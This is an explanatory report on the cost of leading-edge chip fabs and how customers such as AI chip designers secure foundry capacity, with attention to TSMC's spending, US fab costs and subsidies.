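# The Capital Cost of Chip Fabs and How Customers Secure Dedicated Manufacturing Capacity

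## What is a chip fab, and how do chip designers get their chips made?

A chip fab, or fabrication plant, is a factory that makes chips on discs of silicon. Fabs for the most advanced chips cost tens of billions of dollars and take two to three years to build, and most companies whose chips are made in them own no fabs. Nvidia, for instance, designs processors for training and running AI models and pays other companies to make them. This arrangement is flexible as long as the fabs have spare capacity. When they are full, a designer can get too few chips to meet demand, and large buyers try to reserve manufacturing capacity in advance.

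### From blank wafer to AI accelerator

The raw material is a wafer, a polished silicon disc usually 300 mm across. The fab builds many copies of a chip on it at once, layer by layer. For each layer, it deposits a thin film, coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, and projects a pattern onto it, a step called lithography. It then etches away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. Other steps fire ions into the silicon to change how it conducts, heat the wafer, clean it, and polish it flat for the next layer. A modern fab carries out hundreds of tightly controlled steps, according to McKinsey Global Institute. The finest layers of the most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, while older, cheaper machines print the other layers.

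According to ECIA, a trade association for the electronic components business, a chip takes from about 12 weeks to more than six months to make in the fab, depending on the complexity of the process. Final assembly and testing can add four to eight weeks. Even if a fab has space, it has to start a customer's wafers by winter to deliver more chips by summer.

Once the last layer is on, the manufacturer tests the wafer and a saw cuts it into dies, the individual chips. For an ordinary product, the remaining work is fairly simple. A specialised assembly firm mounts the die in a package that connects it to a circuit board, then tests the packaged chip and ships it.

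An AI accelerator, a chip that trains or runs AI models, needs more elaborate packaging because its processor has to exchange data with memory faster than ordinary wiring allows. Advanced packaging puts the processor and memory side by side. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, sells a version called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The packaging line sets the processor dies and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on an interposer, a thin layer with very dense wiring, and then mounts the assembly on a base that connects to the rest of the computer. These packages are growing, and TSMC measures their size in reticles. One reticle is roughly the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. TSMC has made packages of 3.5 reticles since 2024 and is developing one of 9.5. Larger packages use up packaging capacity faster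 because fewer of their interposers fit on each wafer.

The memory comes from a separate industry. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM, stacking memory dies on top of a base die that manages traffic with the processor. The two industries do overlap, though. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) lists HBM base dies among the new orders at Samsung's contract chipmaking business. An accelerator needs processor wafers, memory and packaging, so whichever is scarcest limits how many accelerators anyone can finish.

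### Node, capacity, utilisation and yield

A node is a generation of manufacturing process, such as 3nm or 2nm. The number once described a physical feature of the transistor but now works more like a model name, with smaller numbers for newer processes. Companies also define "advanced" differently. McKinsey uses it for the 22nm to 65nm range, common in cars and industrial equipment, and calls nodes of about 3nm and below "leading-edge". TSMC calls everything at 7nm and below advanced, and earned 74% of its wafer revenue from those nodes in 2025. AI accelerators are advanced chips by TSMC's definition. TSMC began volume production at 2nm in 2025, but much of the AI demand in 2026 was still for its 5nm, 4nm and 3nm lines.

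A fab's capacity is the number of wafers it can process in a month. TSMC's fabs could process more than 17 million 300 mm equivalent wafers in 2025, or about 1.4 million a month. That total includes every process TSMC sells, some of them from the 1990s, so it is a poor guide to how many AI chips the company could make. McKinsey's model fab for 28nm chips processes 400,000 wafers a year, or about 33,000 a month.

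Utilisation is the share of that capacity in use. Fab owners watch it closely because most of their costs don't fall when machines are idle, according to TSMC's *Form 20-F* (2025), the company's annual filing with the US securities regulator. A drop in utilisation can be misleading, because a company that is adding capacity can use a smaller share of it while making more chips. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* gives the utilisation of SMIC, the largest Chinese contract chipmaker, as 95.8% in the third quarter of 2025 and 93.7% in the first quarter of 2026. SMIC had been adding capacity, and its revenue set a record in the later quarter.

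Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. It matters especially for AI chips because their dies are so big. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random, and the share of dies that escape them all is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose a die of 8 square centimetres, near the limit of what a lithography machine can print, has a yield of 70%. That implies about 0.045 defects per square centimetre. On the same wafer, with the same defects, a die half the size would yield 84%. Designers soften the loss by building in spare circuits and switching off the faulty ones, but the penalty for size remains.

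As an illustration, suppose a wafer holds 60 large dies, 70% of them work, and each accelerator uses two. The wafer then yields 42 good dies, enough for 21 accelerators. A production line that runs 10,000 such wafers a month would supply 210,000 accelerators, provided that none are lost in packaging and enough memory is available. If each accelerator uses eight stacks of HBM, they need 1.68 million stacks for each month's output.

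If the yield falls to 50%, each wafer gives 15 accelerators and the same line supplies 150,000, even though its capacity and utilisation have not changed. A customer who reserves wafers has therefore not reserved a fixed number of working chips. Yield also strongly affects which manufacturers can compete for the work. Counterpoint Research says the key to Samsung winning orders at advanced nodes is better yield on its 2nm process.

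### Who designs chips and who makes them

Until the 1980s, companies that designed chips generally also made them. The industry calls such a company an integrated device manufacturer, and Intel is the classic example. This model became harder to sustain as each generation of fabs cost more than the last, because a company had to keep its plant busy with only its own products.

TSMC, founded in 1987, is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. It sells no chips under its own name, so customers can give it their designs without helping a competitor. A foundry pools demand from many customers whose good and bad years do not coincide. In 2025, TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers. Designers pay a price per wafer instead of the enormous fixed cost of a fab, and this made room for fabless companies, which design chips but own no factory. Nvidia, Broadcom and Qualcomm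 are fabless, as is AMD, which made its own processors until it spun off its fabs in 2009. Apple designs the processors for its phones and computers and has a foundry make them. TSMC reports that such "system companies" are increasingly bringing their own designs directly to it.

Some firms make their own chips and also manufacture chips for other companies. Samsung makes memory, designs processors for its own phones and runs a foundry for outside customers. Intel makes its own processors and has opened its fabs to other designers. A customer of either may be buying from a rival. TSMC addresses that worry by promising never to compete with its customers.

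TSMC had 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research, followed by Samsung with 6%, SMIC with 5%, the Taiwanese foundry UMC with 4% and the American GlobalFoundries with 3%. TSMC puts its own share at only 40% for 2025, but it uses a much wider definition of the market that includes packaging, testing and the output of integrated manufacturers other than memory makers. Even the 75% understates TSMC's position for customers who want AI accelerators made, because the market includes many older and simpler chips. GlobalFoundries, which began as AMD's old fabs, abandoned 7nm in 2018. McKinsey counts three companies that make leading-edge chips and only two foundries, TSMC and Samsung, that do so at scale.

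### Why a design cannot simply move

A finished chip design is a set of instructions for one manufacturing process, so a designer who cannot get enough wafers from TSMC cannot simply take the same design to Samsung.

A chip designer depends on the foundry before drawing anything. The foundry supplies a process design kit, a package of data that describes how transistors behave on its process and lets software simulate them. Technology files add the layout rules, such as how close together two wires may run. The designer then assembles much of the chip from blocks, such as the circuit that exchanges data with memory, that the foundry or a partner has already designed and proved in silicon on that process. TSMC's catalogue holds around 93,000 of these blocks. Finally, software checks the whole layout against the foundry's rules, and the foundry makes the masks, the plates that carry the pattern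 of each layer.

A designer who changes foundry has to redo most of this work. The logical description of what the chip does carries over, but the designer has to redraw the physical layout under new rules, find equivalents for the ready-made blocks, repeat the simulations and pay for new masks. The test wafers then take months to pass through the fab and may reveal faults that require another round. Moving between related processes at one foundry is far easier. For example, TSMC gave N3C, a cheaper variant of its 3nm process, layout rules compatible with the earlier versions so that customers could reuse their blocks with little effort.

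A company can design a chip for two foundries from the start, as Apple did in the 2010s when it split its iPhone processors between Samsung and TSMC. *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, quotes an account in which Apple's chip team found this arrangement "nightmarish", and Apple moved to TSMC alone. AMD has used three foundries for different products, which spreads its risk but doesn't give any one chip a second manufacturer.

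ICLE, which defends the industry's present structure, argues that customers are still free to leave and often do. Apple's departure from Samsung supports that. ICLE also cites the move of HiSilicon, the chip design arm of the Chinese company Huawei, from TSMC to SMIC, but HiSilicon had no choice because TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020 to comply with US export controls. On the whole, the evidence suggests that a designer can choose a new foundry for its next product but can do very little to switch foundries for its current one.

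### Who decides what gets made

Foundry customers generally do not place orders far in advance because, according to TSMC, chip technology and product designs change too quickly for them to commit early to a particular product. Fabs take years to build, so TSMC sets its capacity from its own long-term demand forecasts, using information from customers. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that the company plans capacity with customers at least two to three years ahead, according to a call transcript on SemiWiki. A forecast ordinarily does not oblige customers to buy. They make a firm commitment when they place a purchase order, and by then the foundry has already built the fab or decided against it.

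The foundry also decides how to divide the fab's capacity among customers. TSMC's fabs have thousands of different products in progress at any moment, and customers buy processed wafers, with no claim on particular machines. TSMC also prints prototypes for several customers on one wafer so that they can split the cost of the masks. The foundry can shift capacity between processes as well. Counterpoint Research reported in early 2026 that such shifts at TSMC were sending orders to other foundries.

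This matters little to customers when production lines are half empty. But in the second quarter of 2026, TrendForce found that demand for AI processors had fully booked TSMC's 5nm, 4nm and 3nm capacity, and by the third quarter Counterpoint Research still found that demand for advanced nodes and packaging exceeded supply. When capacity is this scarce, how much each customer can sell depends on how much capacity the foundry allocates to it.

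The biggest customers have some bargaining power. TSMC's ten largest accounted for 76% of its revenue in 2024, up from 68% two years before, and the largest alone accounted for 22%, so TSMC would be reluctant to disappoint a buyer of that size. But the buyer's main threat is to take its next design elsewhere, and that wouldn't get it the wafers it needs this year.

In a dedicated capacity contract, the foundry commits the output of a production line or a whole fab to one customer, giving up some of its freedom to allocate that output to anyone else. (TSMC has long called itself a "dedicated" foundry, but it means only that it makes other companies' chips.) A customer can also pay for a claim on part of a line. Some of TSMC's customers have paid in advance to reserve a specified amount of capacity at its fabs.

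## Why does a leading-edge fab cost tens of billions of dollars?

Most of the money goes into machines. In November 2026, TSMC applied for a tax break on a fab it may build in Brazos County, Texas. The application contains one of the few recent cost breakdowns for a single leading-edge fab. The plant would make chips at 2nm or better and cost about $22.6 billion, with about $14 billion for machinery and $8.6 billion for buildings and other property, according to a Taiwanese news report by 黃 (2026), *台積電德州設廠細節曝！擬斥資226億美元搶攻2奈米及更先進製程 減稅成關鍵*. Work would start in 2027 and commercial production in 2031, but TSMC has not yet decided whether to go ahead.

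Machines make up 62% of that bill, but their usual share is higher. The newsletter Construction Physics puts it at 70% to 80%, according to Quartz. Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at the fab builder Exyte, gave similar proportions at an industry conference. He said a whole fab costs more than $20 billion, including $4–6 billion for the facility, according to Semiconductor Digest. Samsung's plan for a fab in Taylor, Texas, is closer to TSMC's. Samsung's application listed $11 billion for machinery and $6 billion for structures and real estate, according to Community Impact (2021), which puts machinery at about 65% of the total.

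The difference is most likely due to location. Blaschitz said construction costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, while the machines cost about the same in both. If a building accounts for 25% of a fab's cost and its price doubles, the building's share rises to 40%. TSMC's and Samsung's Texas plans are both close to that share.

### The building

Much of a fab's building consists of equipment that keeps the production area clean, free of vibration and supplied with utilities. Construction Physics estimates that air handling, exhaust, ultrapure water and other services account for nearly two-thirds of the facility's cost, compared with less than a fifth of the cost of a family house. Intel's fabs have four levels, three of which support the cleanroom on the remaining level, according to the company's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*.

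A cleanroom's air needs constant filtering because a speck of dust can ruin a die. The most advanced fabs meet the strictest class of the international standard, which allows 10 particles about the size of a virus in each cubic metre of air. Filters that catch 99.999% of other particles often cover the whole ceiling. The floor must also be almost still. The strictest vibration standard fabs use limits its movement to 3.12 micrometres per second, so builders put sensitive machines on separate foundations, with gaps between the slabs. The consultancy BCG adds that designers may reinforce 10% to 25% of a fab so it can hold heavy equipment, such as EUV systems, in the future, and that sites prone to earthquakes need further isolation.

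Water and electricity add to the cost. An average fab uses 10 million gallons (38 million litres) of ultrapure water a day, according to a figure cited by Quartz. Purification takes in 40% to 60% more water than the fab uses. A large fab can draw 100 megawatts of power. TSMC's operations in Taiwan used 25.55 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, about 9% of the island's electricity.

According to Exyte, building a very large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, which is 15,000 to 20,000 people working for a year. It also takes 83,000 tons of reinforcing steel, 600,000 cubic metres of concrete and 9,000 kilometres of cable. The cleanroom covers 40,000 square metres, or five to six football pitches, and holds 2,000 machines. Each machine needs an average of 50 connections to power, gases, water, drains and exhaust, or about 100,000 connections in total.

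Fabs have grown quickly. When Intel opened Fab 42 in Arizona in 2020, it had used about 92,000 cubic metres of concrete and installed 1,300 machines, according to the construction magazine ENR. Intel expected to need about 306,000 cubic metres of concrete for the next two fabs on the site, a $20 billion project that began in 2021.

### The machines

If 2,000 machines cost $14–16 billion, the average price is $7–8 million, but prices vary enormously. Lithography machines make up about 20% of a fab's total cost, as much as the building in some fabs, even though a fab has relatively few of them. Machines that deposit films and etch them away account for 40% to 50% of the equipment budget. The remaining machines implant ions and clean, polish, heat and measure wafers.

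An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. The laser turns the tin into a plasma that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5nm. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors instead of lenses. The light bounces off a mask that carries the layer's pattern, and more mirrors shrink the pattern fourfold onto the wafer. The machine prints one small rectangle, called a field, then shifts the wafer and prints the next until it has covered the wafer.

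The finest detail that the machine can print depends on the wavelength and the optics:

smallest detail = k × wavelength / NA

Here NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the mirrors collect, and k depends on the chemistry and the process. LaPedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, gives a resolution of 13nm for the standard machines, which have an NA of 0.33, and 8nm for newer "high-NA" machines, which have an NA of 0.55. Both figures imply a k of about 0.32.

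ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV machines. According to LaPedus, a standard machine starts at $180 million and a high-NA one costs about $400 million; Quartz gives $183 million and $380 million. A high-NA machine can print some patterns in one exposure that would otherwise need two. But its optics shrink the image eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other, which halves the field, the area printed in one exposure. AI processors are often close to the full size of a standard field, so a high-NA machine would have to print each one in two halves and join them precisely, which is expensive and which many lithographers dislike.

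TSMC plans to do without high-NA machines at least through its A13 process, due in 2029. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (July 2026) reports that Intel has shipped the first high-volume processors made with the machines. Intel uses them for particular layers of its 18A process but can print the same layers on standard machines, so it does not yet depend on them. In 2023, BCG expected high-NA machines to be essential below 2nm and named them as one of the main reasons fabs would become more expensive, but TSMC's fabs have not had that increase so far.

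A fab owner with the money may still have to wait for EUV machines, because all leading-edge chipmakers, including memory makers, draw on the same supply from ASML. ASML sold 44 EUV systems in 2024. In its second-quarter 2026 results, ASML (2026) reported capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines that year. It planned to increase that capacity by 30% for 2027, to about 85, and was considering a further 30% increase for 2028.

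### Why each node needs more machines

Each layer of a chip needs its own pass through the cycle of coating, printing and etching, which takes machine time. BCG found that each move to the next major node has historically increased the number of mask layers by 5% to 15%. If a pattern is too fine for one exposure, the fab must split it between two masks and repeat much of the cycle.

More passes per wafer mean either fewer wafers from the same machines or more machines for the same number of wafers. For any one type of machine,

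machines needed = (wafers per month × passes per wafer) / passes per machine per month

Suppose a fab starts 50,000 wafers a month and each needs 20 EUV exposures, for a total of one million exposures a month. If a machine averages 100 wafers an hour, allowing for stoppages, it can do 72,000 exposures in a 30-day month, so the fab needs 14 machines, which cost about $2.5 billion. If each wafer needs 23 exposures instead, the fab needs 16 machines to start the same number of wafers. It also needs more machines for coating, etching, depositing and measuring, and a larger cleanroom to hold them all.

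The most quoted estimate of the cost of a leading-edge fab comes from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). In December 2023, it estimated that a fab that can start 50,000 wafers a month would cost about $28 billion at 2nm and about $20 billion at 3nm, as reported in SemiMedia's *IBS* (2023). That is $560,000 for each wafer of monthly capacity at 2nm and $400,000 at 3nm. With the usual split between machines and building, machines would account for $20–22 billion of the 2nm fab's cost.

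Morphy's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* and Tom's Hardware both relay IBS's explanation that the $8 billion increase comes from the additional EUV machines the 2nm fab needs to keep up the same output. Those machines can explain only part of the increase. At $180 million each, $8 billion would buy 44 of them, as many as ASML sold worldwide in 2024. And if lithography takes about 20% of a fab's cost, the 2nm fab's whole lithography budget is $5.6 billion, less than the increase itself. Most of the increase must come from the other machines that each added layer requires, the new steps needed for a redesigned transistor that the industry adopted at around 2nm, and the larger building.

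The estimate has other limits. IBS forecast the cost before anyone had produced 2nm chips in volume. It assumed a large, fully equipped fab and measured capacity in wafers started, regardless of how many good chips they yield. The 2nm fab's estimated cost of $28 billion is 40% more than $20 billion. The 50% increase that people sometimes cite is IBS's estimate for the cost of a wafer, which it expected to reach $30,000.

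TSMC's Texas plan is cheaper than IBS's fab, even with American construction costs, possibly because it would be smaller. At IBS's equipment cost per unit of capacity, $14 billion of machines would equip a fab for about 31,000 to 36,000 wafers a month. TSMC may also pay less for its machines than IBS assumed.

BCG estimated in 2023 that a fab completed in 2026 would cost $35–43 billion over ten years of ownership. That total includes materials, maintenance, electricity and staff as well as building and equipping the fab, so it isn't directly comparable to the $28 billion estimate.

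### Rock's law and the price of a transistor

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore also passed on a rule, which he credited to Intel board member Arthur Rock, that the cost of a fab doubles every four years. The economics blog Conversable Economist describes the industry as a race between these two trends.

For a long time, Rock's law held up well. A fab cost about $4 million in the early 1970s and about $14 billion by 2015. That is a 3,500-fold increase, or nearly twelve doublings in some 44 years, one every 3.7 years. The industry could bear it because each fab made so many more transistors. If a fab turns out the same number of chips, its cost per transistor changes over t years by a factor of

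2^(t/4) / 2^(t/2) = 2^(−t/4)

so it halves every four years. Over 44 years, that alone makes the factory behind each transistor about 2,000 times cheaper. The real fall was far greater, since later fabs also processed more wafers, and larger ones.

Since 2015, the cost of a single fab has risen much more slowly than Rock's law predicts. At the law's rate of doubling every four years, it would have reached about $94 billion in 2026. TSMC's Texas fab would cost less than a quarter of that. The $165 billion TSMC had committed to its Arizona campus was for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. Quartz argues that this sum matches the law's prediction, but the law applies to a single fab.

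The fall in the cost of a transistor has slowed too, and may have reversed. TSMC's 2nm process fits at most 20% more transistors in the same area than its 3nm process, according to an older article by the research firm SemiAnalysis. If a 2nm wafer costs 50% more, as IBS forecast, each transistor on it costs 25% more (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25), though both inputs are rough. Customers still have reasons to pay, since the newer transistors are faster and use less power, and electricity is a large expense for anyone running AI processors around the clock. But a fab owner can no longer count on each new node to attract new buyers by making transistors cheaper.

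### The United States and Taiwan

Blaschitz said that a fab takes 38 months from permits and design to the first wafers in the United States and 34 in Europe, while one very large fab in Taiwan took about 20. He thinks the main reason is experience, because Taiwanese contractors build fabs so often that they can work from drawings with half of the detail left out.

Permits also slow American projects. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) found that they take about twice as long to obtain as in Taiwan, where the government has set time limits for some approvals. TSMC has tried to use its own construction methods in Arizona, and brought some of its regular Taiwanese builders there to do so. Many chipmakers hire one company to deliver a finished plant, but TSMC takes bids for each part of the job and directs the contractors itself.

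Construction costs twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, but the total cost of a fab differs by less. TSMC's $8.6 billion of buildings in Texas might cost $4.3 billion in Taiwan, while the $14 billion of machines would cost much the same. The whole fab would then cost $22.6 billion in Texas, 23% more than the $18.3 billion it would cost in Taiwan.

Estimates of how much more a finished wafer costs to make in the United States vary widely. The research firm TechInsights modelled the process machine by machine and concluded that TSMC spends less than 10% more on a wafer in Arizona than on the same wafer in Taiwan. TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) attributes the higher estimates, which run from 20% more to double, mostly to a mistake about labour. American workers are much more expensive, but fabs are so automated that labour makes up less than 2% of the cost of a wafer, while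 machines make up more than two-thirds.

Those shares limit how large the gap can plausibly be. If the machines cost the same in both places, everything else accounts for at most a third of a Taiwanese wafer's cost. Those other costs would have to rise by 30% to raise the total by 10%, and quadruple to double it. This assumes that both fabs are equally busy and lose equally few wafers, which may not be true of a new plant.

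Patel and colleagues are more pessimistic. They write that some line items in Arizona make it "many times more expensive" than Taiwanese fabs. That may well be true of particular items, but TechInsights' breakdown makes it unlikely to be true of a whole wafer. They also describe TSMC's earlier attempt to manufacture in the United States. In 1996, TSMC and three of its customers set up WaferTech, a joint venture in Washington state. Nearly every cost exceeded the estimates, the operation took four years to settle down, and its profit margin on identical products stayed 20% to 25% below that of TSMC's Taiwanese fabs. Morris Chang, who founded TSMC, later called the American effort to bring chipmaking home "a very expensive exercise in futility".

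The two views are easier to reconcile if the penalty applies mainly to the first fab at a new site. TechInsights cites a rule of thumb that a first fab with a new workforce costs 150% of the normal amount. Arizona's first fab seems to be past the worst of this penalty. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that by July 2026 the fab was increasing its output and contributing to TSMC's profits. TSMC has also reported an early yield there about four percentage points better than at comparable Taiwanese fabs. Patel and colleagues point out that this comparison overstates Arizona's performance, because the process had already run for two years in Taiwan and most of the early chips were small.

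Suppliers remain a weakness for TSMC's Arizona fab. TSMC says it can get anything it needs in Taiwan within an hour, while the Arizona fab still relies on Asia for many materials. In 2025, an outage at a supplier's gas plant sent impure gases into the fab and forced TSMC to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars.

TSMC's application for a Texas tax break is consistent with a first-fab penalty. The company is weighing Brazos County against more land in Arizona, where it already has staff, suppliers and infrastructure, and it says Texas would be at a clear disadvantage without the tax break.

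### What governments pay

Subsidies lower what the owner pays for a fab without changing what the fab costs, and announced prices usually don't subtract them. The US federal government subsidizes fabs mainly through grants and a tax credit. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the Commerce Department awarded grants of up to $6.6 billion to TSMC's Arizona subsidiary and up to $7.86 billion to Intel. The same law created a tax credit for 25% of eligible capital spending, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025.

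The credit can be worth more than the grants. On a fab with the same bill as the Texas one, a 25% credit on all spending would come to $5.7 billion, more than the $4.3 billion that American construction adds, though some of the spending might not qualify. Taiwan also helps its chipmakers, with credits of 5% on equipment and 25% on research, and cheap land, water and power in its science parks. South Korea's credits cover as much as 25% of the cost of facilities. A chipmaker choosing between countries has to compare these incentives, and the American credit is generous enough to close much of the gap in building costs.

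States and counties compete for fabs by offering smaller incentives. Texas would limit the taxable value of TSMC's property for ten years, according to WinFuture's *TSMC-Planungen* (2026). BCG estimated that state and local taxes make up only 1% to 3% of a fab's cost over ten years. But federal support is the same in Texas and Arizona, so a local tax break can still determine which state a company chooses.

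### How to read an announced price

The largest figures are for whole campuses. TSMC's Arizona project began in 2020 as a $12 billion commitment and had grown to $165 billion by 2025. In July 2026, TSMC added $100 billion for at least four more fabs and for advanced packaging, bringing the total to $265 billion (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*). The plan now covers anywhere from six to more than ten fabs, along with packaging plants and a research centre (EconoTimes, 2026, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion*). Because that range is so wide, dividing the total by the number of fabs gives only a rough cost per fab.

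The total size of TSMC's investment is disputed. *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab* (Faisal, 2026) reports that at the groundbreaking on December 4, 2026, President Trump said the investment had reached $365 billion, while TSMC said it was still $265 billion. *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (EconoTimes, 2026) instead reports that TSMC's chairman announced the extra $100 billion at the ceremony, but it adds that the company and the US government still give $265 billion in their formal statements, so the lower figure is safer to use.

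In mid-2026, only one fab on the site was operating, and it was making 4nm chips. TSMC expected to start moving machines into the second in the last quarter of the year and into the third in September 2027, and was preparing the ground for the fourth.

Other projects show the same gap in cost between a single phase and a full campus. Micron plans to spend up to $100 billion on a New York campus with four cleanrooms, but the trade publication AMTS put the first phase at around $20 billion. LaPedus suggests that a leading-edge fab now costs $55 billion or more, citing the estimate for Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip complex in Texas, but that estimate covers several initial phases.

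Announcements that specify the number of fabs agree much more closely on the cost of each. *TSMC's next US chip plant could land in Sherman* (Wang, 2026) reports that Texas documents describe an unnamed manufacturer's plan for two fabs in Sherman costing $45 billion, or $22.5 billion each. An earlier article on TSMC's Texas plans, *TSMC eyes a multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips* (Stan, 2026), gave a cost of at least $20 billion per fab. Together with the figures of $22.6 billion for Brazos County and $28 billion from IBS, these suggest a reasonable range of $20–28 billion for one fully equipped leading-edge fab in 2026. Fabs for older nodes can cost much less. TSMC's joint venture in Germany has budgeted €10 billion for a fab that will make 28nm and 16nm-class chips.

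Cost figures for a single plant can cover different things. WinFuture reports two totals from TSMC's Texas application, $21.7 billion for the project and $22.6 billion for the whole investment. The larger total includes an on-site mask shop, which many fabs do not have. Samsung's plan for its Taylor site is for $17 billion, while the Office of the Texas Governor's *Announced TSIF Public Listing*, the state's list of semiconductor grants, shows a $250 million award in September 2025 against $4.73 billion of investment.

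A fab's announced price is also a poor guide to how much a company has spent, because the company pays for the building first and for most of the machines years later. According to *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026), TSMC would start work in Brazos County in 2027 but plans to spend most of its $14 billion machine budget in 2030. A company that loses confidence in demand before buying the machines can leave the building empty and keep most of the money. In 2021, Samsung planned to start building at Taylor in January 2022. The project later stalled, and after construction resumed, Samsung was aiming to open the fab in 2026.

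## Why do foundries build less capacity than their customers want?

A foundry pays for a fab years before it sells the wafers, and it can recover little of the money if the orders don't come. When there are too few chips, its customers lose the profit on sales they can't make, but the foundry doesn't bear that loss. The two sides can therefore agree on the demand forecast and still disagree about how much capacity to build.

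### What an idle fab costs

Depreciation spreads the cost of a fab over the years it is in use. TSMC writes off machinery in equal yearly amounts over five years and buildings over 10 to 20. Take IBS's $28 billion 2nm fab, which can start 50,000 wafers a month. Assume that 80% of the money went on equipment with a five-year life and 20% on a building with a 20-year life. Each year's depreciation is

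$22.4 billion / 5 + $5.6 billion / 20 = $4.76 billion

A full fab makes 600,000 wafers a year, so depreciation comes to about $7,900 a wafer. At 60% utilisation it makes 360,000, and depreciation rises to about $13,200 a wafer. The true cost would be slightly higher, because TSMC depreciates only the main structure over 20 years, and cleanrooms and electrical plant over 10. If two-thirds of the building's cost belongs in the 10-year group, depreciation at a full fab rises by about $300 a wafer.

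A fab's profit varies much more than its output. Suppose each wafer sells for $16,000 more than the running costs of making it. A full fab then earns $9.6 billion a year before depreciation and about $4.8 billion after it. At 60% utilisation, it earns $5.8 billion before depreciation and $1 billion after it, so a 40% fall in sales removes almost 80% of the profit. Below about 50% utilisation, the fab loses money. These figures assume that the price holds, which is optimistic when foundries are competing to fill empty lines.

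A fab that fills up late is a much smaller mistake than one that never fills, though. After five years the machines have no book value left but generally still work, and depreciation in a full fab drops below $500 a wafer. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst observed that a node's revenue used to peak in its second or third year of production and can now be higher in the fourth or fifth. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said this happens because new waves of customers keep arriving.

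### What TSMC has spent

TSMC raised its capital spending sharply in 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage, then let it fall in 2023 and again in 2024. In *TSMC Risk*, an article in his technology business newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson blames the present shortage on the lower spending in those two years. TSMC reports spending $29.8 billion in 2024, $40.9 billion in 2025, and $101 billion from 2023 to 2025, which implies about $30 billion for 2023.

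The cuts were easy to defend at the time because makers of cars, industrial equipment and connected devices were working through surplus stock. TSMC shipped 12.9 million wafers in 2024, about 76% to 81% of the 16–17 million its fabs could make. Even in 2025, when AI customers could not get enough wafers, it shipped 15 million out of a possible 17–18 million, because a foundry can run out of 3nm capacity while its older lines are partly idle.

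TSMC set its 2026 capital budget at $52–56 billion in January and raised it to $60–64 billion in July, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Analysts had expected $53.6 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). In October the company raised its forecast for the year's sales growth but left the budget unchanged, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports.

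| Year | Capital spending | Revenue | Spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | $90.1 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | $122.4 billion | 33% |
| 2026 (company forecasts) | $60–64 billion | about $176 billion | 34–36% |

TSMC has kept investing about a third of its revenue, so most of the surge in its spending comes from growth in sales. The money also buys less than it did. Wei said in July that part of the increase reflected higher prices for machines.

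TSMC used to stop expanding a node once capacity reached the target, but it has changed that practice. 张's *台积电法说会* reports that Wei said in October that the company was adding four 3nm fabs, two in Tainan, Taiwan, and one each in Arizona and Japan, and that its 2nm capacity would more than double in 2027. It also reports that analysts' average forecast for TSMC's spending in 2027 is $75 billion, with UBS forecasting $90 billion.

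Wei told TSMC's investors in January that the 2026 budget would add almost nothing to that year's output and only a little to 2027's, and that the spending was meant for 2028 and 2029. Until then, TSMC is converting 5nm machines to 3nm work and trying to get more wafers out of its existing lines.

### Why Wei is cautious

An analyst asked Wei in January whether the demand for AI chips was real. "I'm also very nervous about it", he answered, and said that spending so much carelessly would be a "big disaster" for TSMC. He had spent three or four months questioning his customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. The cloud companies showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses. He also checked their finances and concluded that they were "very rich". He said he did not know whether the chip industry could have three to five good years in a row.

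By July he was more confident and expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he would not rule out a dip before then. But he still doubted customers' combined forecasts. He said on TSMC's call that he believed every customer told him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". Chief executives are paid to be aggressive, and if three chip designers each sincerely expect to win half of a market, they will together ask for enough wafers to supply it one and a half times over.

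TSMC checks the progress of AI data centres, their locations and their supply of racks to make sure that its customers are not stockpiling chips. By October it was sending its own staff to inspect construction and power supplies at sites in the United States, 张 reports.

Having customers whose bad years don't coincide has traditionally protected foundries, but the AI boom has weakened that protection. High-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators and other server and PC chips, accounted for 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 58% in 2025. When an analyst asked about how concentrated TSMC's business was, Wei replied that many new players were entering the AI industry. But many of them depend on spending by the same few cloud companies, so they only partly reduce the risk.

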